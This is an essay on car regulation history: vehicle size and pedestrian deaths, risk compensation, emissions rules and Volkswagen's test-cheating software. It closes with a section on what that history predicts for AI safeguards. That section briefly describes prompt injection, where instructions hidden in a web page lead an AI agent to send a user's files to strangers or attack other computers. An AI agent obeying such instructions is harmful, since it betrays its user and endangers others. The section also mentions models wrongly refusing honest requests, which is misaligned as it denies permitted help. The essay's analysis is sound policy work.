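A 2,000 kg vehicle that hits a parked 1,500 kg car at 45 mph pushes it to about 26 mph, while a 3,000 kg vehicle pushes it to 30 mph. The same two vehicles would push a 70 kg pedestrian to 43.5 and 44 mph. The extra tonne hardly matters to the pedestrian, so weight is mainly a danger to people in smaller vehicles.

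Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, used three statistical methods to measure the danger that heavier vehicles pose to others. Their data covered 4.8 million police-reported collisions in eight states, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. When the struck vehicle's weight was held constant, being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50 percent. They estimated the total cost that drivers impose on others through accidents at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon.

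Height made these crashes worse because an SUV's or pickup's stiff front structure sat above the part of a car designed to crumple, and the larger vehicle could ride up over the car's bonnet. Beginning in 2009, carmakers redesigned the fronts of light trucks under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped arrange. This is some evidence that an industry will protect third parties without a mandate, but the results were uneven. In 2016, SUVs were still 28 percent more likely than cars to kill someone in a car they hit, and pickups were 158 percent more likely, according to figures Saylor cites.

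IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* reports further improvement between 2011–16 and 2017–22. It also argues that extra size now adds little to the buyer's safety. If so, many people are paying for protection they won't get, and β, the share of the benefit they recognise, is above one. With better information, even people who care nothing about strangers might then buy smaller cars.

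Witnesses at the 2003 hearing blamed rollovers and mismatched vehicles for about 2,000 deaths a year each. The hearing also led to a law on rollovers, which mainly kill a vehicle's own occupants. Within two years Congress ordered a rollover standard, and NHTSA then required electronic stability control on all new vehicles by 2011. NHTSA left mismatch, which endangers people in other vehicles, to the voluntary commitment. Saylor sees this as typical of an agency that thinks of safety as consumer protection. It also fits poorly with the claim that markets protect buyers and law protects everyone else, since this law mainly protected buyers.

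### Taller fronts and pedestrians

A tall vehicle front can hit an adult in the chest or head and push them down to the road and under the wheels, instead of rolling them onto the bonnet.

*The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) matched 3,375 American crashes from 2016 to 2021 with a Canadian database of vehicle dimensions. Each crash involved one vehicle and one pedestrian, and 308 of the pedestrians died. The database doesn't list front-end height, so Tyndall estimated it from the height of the roof and the side window. The analysis adjusted for the vehicle's speed, the speed limit, daylight, weather and the pedestrian's age and sex, among other factors.

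| Comparison | Increase in the chance that the pedestrian dies |
|---|---|
| Compact SUV instead of a car | 63% |
| Pickup instead of a car | 68% |
| Full-size SUV instead of a car | 99% |
| Front 10 cm higher, all pedestrians | 22% |
| Front 10 cm higher, men | 19% |
| Front 10 cm higher, women | 31% |
| Front 10 cm higher, children | 81% |

When Tyndall included the vehicle's height, weight and body type together, only height remained statistically significant. This fits the physics, as does the greater danger to women and children, who are shorter on average. But Tyndall excluded most of the original 13,783 crashes because the police had not recorded the speed or some other detail. Deaths were more common in the crashes that remained.

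Tyndall's measure also leaves out the slope of the bonnet. In an IIHS study, *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024) measured front height and shape from photographs of 2,958 vehicle models and model years, and compared them with deaths in 17,897 crashes in seven states. Shape seems to matter as well as height. GAO's *Could Blind Spots in Larger Vehicles Be Putting Pedestrians and Cyclists at Greater Risk?* cites research linking blunt fronts, like those on many trucks and SUVs, to a higher risk of death.

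A June 2026 *New York Times* analysis of federal crash records and vehicle dimensions found that each extra inch of bonnet height raised the odds of a pedestrian's death by 2.8 percent, according to ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026). That is 11 to 12 percent per 10 cm, about half of Tyndall's estimate. The *Times* also found that 39 percent of vehicles on American roads are tall enough to knock an average man to the pavement, up from 29 percent in 2002.

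Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object to all studies of this type because such studies look only at crashes that happened. If people who buy pickups drive differently from people who buy small cars, the comparison may partly reflect differences between the drivers. It also does not measure whether a pickup is more or less likely to hit someone. Adjusting for speed and darkness only partly addresses these problems.

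An earlier study by Tyndall partly answers the objection. It compared total pedestrian deaths, not just deaths per crash, across American metropolitan areas from 2001 to 2019, and found that deaths rose most where vehicle size increased most. Larger vehicles may also hit more people. GAO found that turning SUVs and vans posed a greater risk to pedestrians than turning cars did, possibly because their drivers cannot see as well.

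A safety rule for occupants made drivers' view of the road worse. In 2009 NHTSA began requiring roofs to withstand three times the vehicle's weight, to keep them from collapsing in a rollover. Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* reports that many carmakers complied by thickening the pillars beside the windscreen, which hide more of the road from the driver. Over two decades the hidden area in front of a Chevrolet Silverado nearly doubled, though its taller bonnet probably contributed too. The Ford F-150's hidden area grew by only about 25 percent, so a strong roof does not have to reduce the driver's view as much as the Silverado's changes did.

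### Do people drive worse when they feel safer?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the federal safety rules of the 1960s had shifted harm from drivers to pedestrians. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) described the pattern behind this result, in which deaths and injuries among drivers had fallen but accidents and pedestrian injuries had risen well above what Peltzman's method predicted.

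The theory is reasonable, because a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less to lose by hurrying, and a pedestrian gets none of the extra protection. But a complete offset requires a very large change in behaviour. If a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40 percent, drivers must have 67 percent more crashes for as many of them to die as before. Most people at the time were not wearing their belts, so belts are unlikely to have made them feel much safer.

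Later studies mostly found a small effect or none. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset.

Laws requiring seat belt use provide a better test, because states passed them at different times. If belted drivers become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die after such a law takes effect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for this. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted,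 occupant deaths fell by 5 to 9 percent, and deaths outside the car did not change significantly.

A few of their alternative calculations did show more deaths outside the car. For example, when they gave populous states more weight, pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose significantly in three of four versions after a state strengthened an existing belt law. Added deaths outside the car could therefore still offset some of the lives saved inside it.

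Winston still thinks that riskier driving by better-protected drivers is a serious problem. Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2006 study, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also note that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent in studies of crashes, but by only about 10 percent in studies of whole states. They attribute much of the gap to methods that ignore drivers' behaviour. But state studies mostly measure the effect of a law, which changes the habits of only some people. If belts halve the risk of death and another fifth of people start wearing them because of a law, deaths will fall by roughly 10 percent even if nobody drives any differently.

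Peltzman has since called the 1975 research "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), he says his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

### Did fuel-economy rules make vehicles bigger?

If regulation pushed carmakers towards large vehicles, buyers' wish for protection is less to blame for them. American fuel-economy rules set easier targets for light trucks than for cars, and they define light trucks broadly. A family vehicle with four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance can count as a light truck, so carmakers have a reason to build it higher off the ground.

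Since the 2011 model year, a vehicle's target has also depended on its footprint, the rectangle between its four wheels:

footprint = wheelbase × track width.

The larger the footprint, the fewer miles per gallon the vehicle has to achieve, within upper and lower limits. Each company must then meet an average of its own vehicles' targets. Suppose it sells equal numbers of a small car with a target of 50 miles per gallon and a large one with a target of 30. Its standard is

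2 / (1/50 + 1/30) = 37.5 miles per gallon.

If it stops selling the small car, its standard drops to 30. The company may burn more fuel and still comply.

However, the footprint formula does not reward a taller bonnet, because it measures only length and width. Any incentive to build taller vehicles would have to come from the definition of a truck. Crandall and Graham made the opposite complaint about the older rules in 1989, arguing that those rules had made cars lighter and so caused 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over ten years. Tyndall notes that their analysis generally ignored the danger heavier cars pose to other people.

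NHTSA now blames the rules as well. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which NHTSA's administrator signed on 25 September, says that "regulatory distortions" led carmakers to make design decisions that did not match what buyers wanted, though its summary does not name size as one of the distortions. The rule resets the standards for model years 2022 to 2031 and changes how NHTSA classifies vehicles.

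There are good reasons to doubt that regulation was the main cause. Annual production of light trucks more than tripled between 1980 and 1998, long before the footprint formula, although the separate truck standard was already in place. Fuel prices also mattered. NBER reports that average vehicle weight fell from 4,060 to 3,228 pounds between 1975 and 1980, as petrol became expensive and the first fuel-economy rules arrived. Weight began to rise once petrol was cheap again, and by 2005 it had returned to its 1975 level.

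Cars are also growing in Europe, which doesn't have the American truck category. ETSC describes a 2026 study by the campaign groups T&E and Clean Cities, which found that new cars there get about half a centimetre taller each year. Earlier work by T&E found bonnets rising at the same rate. The 2026 study forecasts that, if current trends continue, about 2,600 more people outside cars will die between 2026 and 2040 than if new cars returned to their 2010 to 2015 sizes. The growth in Europe suggests that demand is a cause, though Europe has its own fuel rules, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Relaxing the American fuel standards might not shrink vehicles, because it would weaken the incentive to enlarge a vehicle for an easier target but also make vehicles that use more fuel cheaper to sell.

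### How much of the rise in deaths can size explain?

Annual pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by about 3,100 between 2010 and 2021. The table compares that rise with several estimates of how many deaths large vehicles cause. The strictest limit on bonnet height comes from a second calculation by Tyndall, reported in Streetsblog's *Study* (2024).

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Compared with the rise of 3,100 |
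|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*: growth in bonnet height since the early 2000s | 200–400 | 6–13% |
| Tyndall: replace every light truck with a car | 460 | 15% |
| Tyndall: limit fronts to 1.25 m | 509 | 16% |
| Tyndall: limit fronts to about 1.1 m | 1,350 | 44% |

Only the first row measures growth. The other rows include the danger from large vehicles that were already on the road before deaths began to rise, so they overstate how much vehicle size added to the increase.

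Tyndall's data allow a higher estimate. The median front-end height of vehicles that hit pedestrians rose by 6 cm between 2016 and 2021. If each extra 10 cm raises the pedestrian's risk of death by 22 percent, that change made collisions about 13 percent deadlier and accounted for roughly 830 deaths in 2021. This is a little over a quarter of the increase in pedestrian deaths since 2010, but it relies on the larger of the two estimates for the effect of height and on a short period. Vehicle size probably explains about a tenth of the increase in deaths, and perhaps as much as a quarter. It could explain more if poor visibility is making drivers of large vehicles hit more people, because none of these calculations measures that effect well.

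Speed has a much larger effect on any one crash. In Tyndall's results, going from 30 to 40 mph raises the chance of death by 111 percent, so a front 10 cm higher adds about as much danger as driving 3 mph faster. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* estimates that slowing from 30 to 25 mph cuts the risk of serious injury from 50 to 32 percent. But speed can explain the rise in deaths only if drivers are hitting people at higher speeds than they used to. GAO found that deaths grew most in crashes above 30 mph, which suggests that higher speeds may be part of the explanation.

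A pedestrian hit at night is about three times as likely to die as one hit in daylight under otherwise similar conditions. Because the number of dark hours has not changed, darkness can explain an increase in pedestrian deaths only if more people are walking on unlit roads or drivers are watching less carefully.

Phones are the obvious reason drivers might be paying less attention, and they spread at about the time deaths rose. But Carscoops points out that most other rich countries have had no similar rise, though people there have phones too. Phones may still do more harm on American roads, where a distracted driver is more likely to be going fast in a tall vehicle.

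## Why did cleaner exhaust need the Clean Air Act?

Cleaner exhaust needed a law because a driver who cleans up one car gets almost none of the benefit. American carmakers fitted pollution controls mainly when and where a government required them, first in California and then nationwide. The Clean Air Act of 1970 pushed them to adopt the catalytic converter, although they met its strictest limits years late. New cars now emit over 99 percent less of the main pollutants per mile than 1960s cars did. Limits on those pollutants remain in late 2026, but the federal government has repealed its separate limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

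### One car among three million

Chevrolet told owners in the manual for its 1970 models that the pollutants from a single car were "insignificant" and became a problem only when multiplied by millions of vehicles. This was true, and it explains why clean exhaust is hard to sell.

Los Angeles County had about three million cars in the late 1950s, and a device to clean their exhaust would have cost around $150. Suppose every owner would have paid $300 to be rid of exhaust smog. If they all bought the device, each would be $150 better off. But an owner who bought it alone would remove a three-millionth of the smog and get a hundredth of a cent's worth of benefit. Nearly all of the device's $300 benefit would go to other people.

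A car owner could sensibly refuse to buy an exhaust-cleaning device from a dealer and then vote for a law requiring it, because the law would also clean up everyone else's car. People who refuse to buy the device may still care about clean air, including the air they breathe.

Drivers have less selfish reason to reduce their exhaust than to avoid hitting pedestrians. A driver who hits a pedestrian may face a damaged car and a lawsuit, but nobody can trace a stranger's stinging eyes to one exhaust pipe.

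In 1970, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that individual buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) reports that Myers also quoted a leading car engineer who thought consumers' wishes were "increasingly in conflict with the needs of society".

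Better information has done little to make car buyers care about exhaust pollution. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, found no evidence that buyers value lower air pollution from their cars or even know how much their cars pollute. New American cars now carry a smog rating from 1 to 10, but it appears in small print on the fuel-economy sticker with little explanation.

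### Los Angeles smog and the first rules

Los Angeles County created an air pollution control district in 1947, which first tackled visible smoke. But the smoke did not account for the eye irritation and damaged crops. The chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit discovered that sunlight helps ozone and other substances react with petrol vapour, producing irritants and haze. In 1948 more than 2,000 tons of these vapours, called hydrocarbons, entered the county's air each day, including about 850 tons from motor vehicles. By 1959 the district thought car exhaust caused 60 to 66 percent of the smog.

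These figures come from *Separate Appendix to Defendants’ Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a collection of official documents that carmakers gave the Supreme Court when Washington and other states sued them. The carmakers chose the documents, so the collection may make them look more cooperative, and pollution control harder, than a neutral selection would.

The carmakers organised joint research on exhaust in 1953 and were spending about $1 million a year on it by 1958. A 1959 California legislative report praised their cooperation but listed several obstacles. No exhaust device yet suited cars already on the road, and the cheapest would cost $125 to $200. The report also expected "buyer opposition" and doubted that anyone outside California would want a device.

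California first required a simpler device for the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, into which gases leak past the pistons. A 1963 law ordered owners of used cars to fit one during 1965, in a month set by the last digit of their number plate. Many owners complained of high bills, bad workmanship and damaged engines. State officials received more than 20,000 complaints about 4 million installed devices, or about one for every 200 devices. They usually blamed the mechanics.

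The legislature suspended the rule for used cars early in 1965, within weeks of its start. Later that year it kept the requirement for 1963 and newer models and, in some areas, for 1955 to 1962 models when they changed owners. It also required exhaust controls on every 1966 model. California eventually introduced compulsory programmes for older cars again, covering 1955–65 and 1966–70 models, which *California Retrofit Emission Control Program* (2021) describes.

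Carmakers responded to the 1966 requirement with new equipment. For its California cars, Ford developed a system that pumped fresh air into the exhaust ports so that unburned fuel could burn there, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*. *Regulation of Automotive Air Pollution* reports that manufacturers did not make pollution controls standard on all cars until 1965, when federal legislation was pending.

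In a 1970 advertisement, General Motors said that all its 1970 cars for California had controls on fuel vapour, and that cars for the rest of the country would get them a year later. The company could already build the equipment but did not make it standard everywhere. It may have needed time to expand production, but it would have had a reason to hurry if buyers had wanted the feature.

### The 1969 agreement to compete

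In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. The charges in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* covered research, manufacture, installation and the purchase of patents. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the alleged "hindering and delaying" went back to 1953, the year the joint research began, and that the government had encouraged the companies to work together.

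The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. The companies admitted no guilt and paid no fine. The settlement, a consent decree dated 29 October 1969, barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

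Since there was no trial, the decree doesn't prove that the companies held back a working device. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* records that later plaintiffs challenged a 1955 agreement under which carmakers shared their patents, but conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay. Sharing patents could have spread a good invention faster, but it could also have removed a company's reason to look for one.

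The carmakers did have a motive to avoid competing on exhaust devices. Although a company could advertise better airbags, as Chrysler later did, it could not charge buyers much for a better exhaust device, and developing one might show regulators that they could require such a device on every car. An agreement not to compete would therefore have suited the whole industry, whether or not one existed.

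### A 90 percent cut by 1975

Federal limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide began with 1968 models. The next year, some in the industry thought the work was finished. In a paper titled "We've done the job—What's Next?", Charles Heinen, who ran emission control at Chrysler, argued that exhaust was less harmful to health than people claimed, because residents of Los Angeles lived at least as long as other Americans. This was weak evidence, since many things besides smog affect how long people live.

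At a White House meeting in 1969, carmakers agreed to cut emissions substantially by 1980. Congress set earlier deadlines in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had to fall 90 percent from the 1970 limits by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides, which also help form smog, had to fall by a similar amount by 1976.

The table gives the limits for cars in grams per mile, mostly from Jacobsen and colleagues.

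| | Carbon monoxide | Hydrocarbons | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car before federal limits | 90 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Limit in 1970 | 34 | 4.1 | None |
| Limit that the 1970 law called for | 3.4 in 1975 | 0.41 in 1975 | 0.4 in 1976 |
| Limit in force in 1975 and 1976 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Model year when the called-for limit arrived | 1981 | 1980 | 1994 |

Engineers could not meet all three limits just by adjusting the engine. Adding air to the fuel burns it more completely, which reduces carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but tends to produce more nitrogen oxides. Using less air does the opposite. Adding much more air could in theory keep all three pollutants low, but it made the engines of the time misfire and stall.

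General Motors thought it would need a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust by passing it over precious metals. Ernest Starkman, the company's vice president for environmental activities, testified that GM had tested more than 600 catalysts from 42 suppliers (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, 1972). Experimental cars could meet the 1975 limits when new, but none had met them for the required 50,000 miles. Some catalysts had failed within 5,000 miles, and in some cars emissions had more than tripled by the end of the test.

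Starkman asked for another year. He also cited a government report that put the cost of the rules at $95.1 billion over a decade and the benefits at no more than $46.3 billion. The report attributed most of the cost to the nitrogen oxide limit.

Senator Thomas Eagleton, who chaired the hearing, objected that the companies were relying on a National Academy of Sciences report based mainly on their own data. He also got Starkman to confirm that General Motors had annual sales of about $28 billion. The $182 million it spent on emission control in 1971 was about 0.65 percent of that, so the company was making a serious effort but could probably have made a larger one.

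Lee Iacocca of Ford, who was also fighting the airbag rule, claimed that the emission standards could stop American car production. But by early 1973, Honda and Mazda had shown that the 1975 limits could be met, with cars that stayed within them for 50,000 miles in tests by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). These cars were small, so the American companies may still have been right that large cars were harder to clean up.

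The Act allowed EPA to postpone the 1975 limits for only one year, under strict conditions. EPA refused the carmakers' request for a delay, they went to court, and the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back. EPA reconsidered the request in its *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), dated 11 April, and then granted the extra year with weaker interim limits. Congress later granted more extensions. In 1977 the carmakers, supported by the car workers' union, were asking for a fourth extension.

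Even the interim limits allowed only half as much hydrocarbon as the 1974 limit and about half as much carbon monoxide, and carmakers developed and installed catalytic converters to comply. The converters also needed a new fuel, unleaded petrol, because lead coats the metals inside them and stops them working. Drivers who wanted a converter would have needed petrol stations everywhere to sell this fuel, which is another reason converters were unlikely to spread through individual purchases.

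Some of the delays were more justified than others. The nitrogen oxide limit was the hardest and most expensive part of the law to meet, and the industry did not settle on a converter that treated all three pollutants until about 1981. The five- and six-year delays for the other two pollutants are harder to defend, given the evidence from Honda and Mazda.

The predicted economic damage did not appear. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total sales of new cars.

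### How much the standards achieved

Jacobsen and colleagues collected test results for nearly every new American car and light truck sold between 1972 and 2020, and for a sample of older ones. Average carbon monoxide emissions fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to 0.5 grams in 2020. Hydrocarbons fell by 99.7 percent and nitrogen oxides by 99.5 percent.

Technology might have reduced emissions even without the standards, so the researchers compared emissions as limits changed at different times and by different amounts for cars and trucks, for different pollutants, and in California and the rest of the country. Emissions fell when and where the limits tightened. Making a limit 10 percent stricter reduced emissions by about 5 to 10 percent. The researchers concluded that the standards caused between half and all of the decline.

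This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for Europe's pedestrian law, because it includes more comparisons and the outcome is easier to measure. The result also held when the researchers accounted for petrol prices, fuel-economy rules and changes in fuel. Engineers told them that the technologies that make a car nicer to drive do not reduce its pollution, so carmakers had no reason besides regulation to reduce it.

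The range is still wide, and at the lower end something else caused half of the decline. Carmakers often did better than the limits required, but Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this to the threat of recalls. The EPA checks cars several years after they are built. Between 1975 and 2008, companies recalled about 80 million vehicles over emissions, or 16 percent of those sold, though some of the recalls were for minor paperwork.

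The rules cut pollution, but not as cheaply as they could have. They apply mainly to new cars, while most pollution comes from cars more than 10 to 15 years old. Stricter limits can also raise the price of new cars, which encourages people to keep their old ones longer. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that higher annual fees on old, dirty vehicles would bring benefits of about $300 billion. But poorer households drive more of those vehicles, so the fees could burden them most.

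Economists usually prefer to tax pollution itself, which would give every driver a reason to pollute less. But measuring what each car emits on the road is expensive and inaccurate, and the researchers believe no government has ever taxed it directly. They estimate that the standards introduced in the 2000s still produced benefits worth 10 to 15 times their costs.

### When neither buyer nor seller wants to comply

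A car's owner has almost no selfish reason to keep its pollution controls working, and there is a market for equipment that disables them. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. White's Diesel Performance In* describes a proposed settlement in which a seller of this equipment would pay a $10,000 penalty and stop selling it. Regular emission tests can catch some of this tampering, but only about 10 percent of American counties require them, and some owners manipulate the tests.

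Carmakers can cheat on a much larger scale. As early as 1970, a questioner told General Motors that its prototypes had met the federal limits but four out of five of its production cars had not, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Is It a Kandy Kolored Streamline Baby*. The company's representative replied that the data covered 1968 and 1969 models, not the current ones.

In the 1990s General Motors recalled some 470,000 Cadillacs, which cost it $45 million in fines and repairs. WardsAuto's *Cadillac Recall to Cost GM $45 Million* explains that the company had added a computer chip to stop the engines stalling at low speed with the air conditioning on. The chip sent more fuel to the engines, which increased carbon monoxide emissions. General Motors denied knowing that this would break the emissions limits, and a later WardsAuto article defended the cars because they passed the official test.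 If they did pass, the test missed the conditions in which the chip increased emissions.

Volkswagen cheated deliberately by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. The software could recognise the test because the test fixes the car's speed for every second of a 30-minute run on rollers, a pattern that ordinary driving never matches. The scandal became public in 2015 and cost the company $22 billion, the largest settlement in the history of the American car industry.

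The Toyota RAV4's passenger side was also weak because Toyota designed for a test, but that weakness could hurt a buyer's family in a crash. Volkswagen's customers could drive for years without noticing that their cars polluted more than they should. Roadside sensors can measure exhaust as cars pass, and a car's software cannot easily detect the sensors, but their readings are too imprecise to judge individual cars. Regulators therefore have to look for cheating themselves, because buyers lack the means and have little reason to do it.

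### Where the American rules stand in late 2026

On 12 February 2026, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. The finding had been the legal basis for limiting those gases, and EPA repealed the limits at the same time. *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal took effect on 20 April and covered cars and trucks from the 2012 model year on.

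Jones (2026) points out in *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules* that EPA did not repeal its limits on older concerns such as carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Carmakers therefore still need catalytic converters. The fuel-economy rules are separate, though the government has also reset those.

Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the withdrawal on 19 March. The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Health and environmental groups have also sued over the procedure EPA followed (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

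In July, many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could redo part of its analysis. They said EPA had replaced a report by climate sceptics with new calculations that the public never had a chance to see. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a commentary hostile to the challengers, Menton (2026) calls their reason trivial and accuses them of stalling. But delay hurts the challengers, because the limits remain repealed while the case goes on.

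California's powers are also in dispute. The Clean Air Act lets the state set stricter vehicle standards if EPA grants it a waiver. In 2025, after lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and others, Congress cancelled California's authority to ban new petrol cars from 2035. California has sued, and the case is pending.

In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. It argued that they were regulations, which the Senate can repeal by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most laws need. The federal government also sued California's air regulator that month. On 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, temporarily blocked the plan to repeal the waivers and ordered EPA to restore the earlier situation as far as it could. Shepardson (2026) explains in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that success for the administration would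 bar California indefinitely from regulating exhaust, and that a later president could not easily restore the state's powers.

### Can a rule last when its beneficiaries are scattered?

Many people benefit from cleaner exhaust, but they are hard to organise, and each gains only a little from any one rule. Carmakers are few and have a lot of money at stake, so one might expect them to win in the end. The repeal of the greenhouse-gas limits fits this prediction.

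The limits on smog-forming pollutants do not fit this pattern. Their beneficiaries are scattered too, yet the limits have lasted for more than half a century and become much stricter. The industry mainly succeeded in delaying them. The public breathed dirtier air for years as a result, but the final target stayed in place, so engineers still had to work towards it.

One possible reason is that Congress wrote the 90 percent cuts into the law. EPA could suspend them for a year but not abolish them, so carmakers had to persuade Congress to grant any further relief. The greenhouse-gas limits, by contrast, relied on an EPA finding that a later administration could try to withdraw without Congress. But Congress can also block emissions rules, as it did in 2025 when it voted against California's petrol-car ban.

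Smog limits and greenhouse gas limits also benefit different people. Los Angeles residents could see smog and feel it in their eyes, and they lived in the state that first regulated it. Limiting greenhouse gases mostly helps people in other countries and in the future, who cannot vote in American elections. Greenhouse gases are also harder to cut, because no cheap device removes carbon dioxide from exhaust the way a converter removes carbon monoxide, so repealing the limits on them saves carmakers more than repealing the older limits would.

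How noticeable a rule's burden is may matter as much as who benefits. In 1965 California dropped its crankcase rule for most used cars but kept it for newer ones, although both requirements protected the same people from the same smog. Owners of used cars had to find a mechanic and pay a bill, while buyers of new cars paid as part of the price and probably never noticed. The seat belt interlock protected the people who had to use it, but the requirement lasted only about 14 months because the device annoyed them every time they drove.

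Scattered beneficiaries can also have powerful representatives. An insurer saved the automatic restraint rule in the 1980s because fewer injuries meant fewer claims. States and health groups now play a similar role for clean air. California, the first state to set stricter rules of its own, can also keep doing so as long as it keeps its waivers.

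## What does this history predict for AI safeguards?

Car history suggests that AI companies will compete to protect their customers. It also suggests that protection for everyone else will begin as voluntary promises, become law late and remain easy to weaken. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern, but two do not. American states began passing laws on the most advanced AI within three years of ChatGPT's release, far sooner than governments acted on pedestrian safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back its most capable model to protect outsiders, although no law required it to.

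### Whom each safeguard protects

The table sorts six AI safeguards by who gains most from them.

| Safeguard | Who gains most | What it does for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers | Customer | Makes the product more useful |
| Data-privacy terms | Customer | Keep business secrets and personal details private |
| Resistance to hijacked instructions | Both | Keeps strangers from taking over the customer's AI agent |
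| Refusal to help with weapons or fraud | Others | Little, and sometimes blocks an honest request |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Others | Little, and may delay the product |
| Incident reports | Others | Give some warning of faults |

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as answering email or buying things. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. If the agent obeys them, it may send its user's files to a stranger or attack somebody else's computer. A safeguard against these attacks is like automatic emergency braking (AEB), because customers who want it to protect themselves also protect other people.

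Refusals are harder to sell than soft bonnets, which take nothing away from the driver. A refusal denies a fraudster the help they wanted, and a model may also refuse an honest chemistry teacher by mistake. The value to the buyer, *b* in the earlier model of a purchase, is then negative, so a customer who cared nothing for strangers would prefer a product without the safeguard even if the safeguard were free.

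The same safeguard can protect the customer in one product and a third party in another. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, accuracy protects the customer. In software that assesses defendants before trial, it protects the defendants. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that bias in such software is more likely to harm the accused than the authorities who bought it.

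### What the car record predicts

If AI follows the same pattern as cars, companies will advertise accuracy and privacy and keep improving both without a law.

AI safeguards that protect people other than the user will probably develop more like Europe's pedestrian rules. Carmakers offered voluntary pedestrian protections in 2001 only after the European Commission had threatened a law, and the law then copied most of their offer. Later governments will probably also be able to delay or repeal such laws, as the United States did with its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

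Some safeguards that protect people other than the customer will probably spread without a law if they come with something customers want. Euro NCAP created this link for cars by making pedestrian protection a condition of its five-star rating.

The prediction would look wrong if companies gave up substantial sales to protect outsiders when no law required it, or if legislators regularly demanded more than the industry was already doing.

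### The case for relying on customers

Anthropic's leaders have made the best-known case that safety is good for sales. At a WIRED event in December 2025, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, compared publishing a model's flaws with a carmaker releasing crash-test studies. On this view, openness about faults attracts customers. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* reports that she later told students, "It's actually really good for business to be safe."

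This has some support. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win over large businesses. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes the company's hope that competition will start a "race to the top", in which rivals have to match its safety practices.

Corporate customers may also be better at judging safety than car buyers were. A bank can test a model before buying it. If the bank's chatbot helps someone defraud its depositors, the bank may face lawsuits and lose business, so it has a financial reason to protect some people who never chose the model.

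But the bank loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to plan a poisoning in another country. Corporate demand should therefore reduce harms that people can trace to the buyer much more than other harms.

The crash-test comparison has a similar limit. For their first two decades, American crash ratings measured only how well a car protected its occupants. A published error rate resembles those ratings because it helps customers protect themselves. Published evidence that a model will help someone make a weapon is more like a pedestrian score, which carmakers could ignore for years with little consequence.

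Who does the testing also matters. Unless outsiders can check its findings, an AI company that publishes its own results is more like Ford with its 1956 crash brochures than like Euro NCAP, which tests cars independently.

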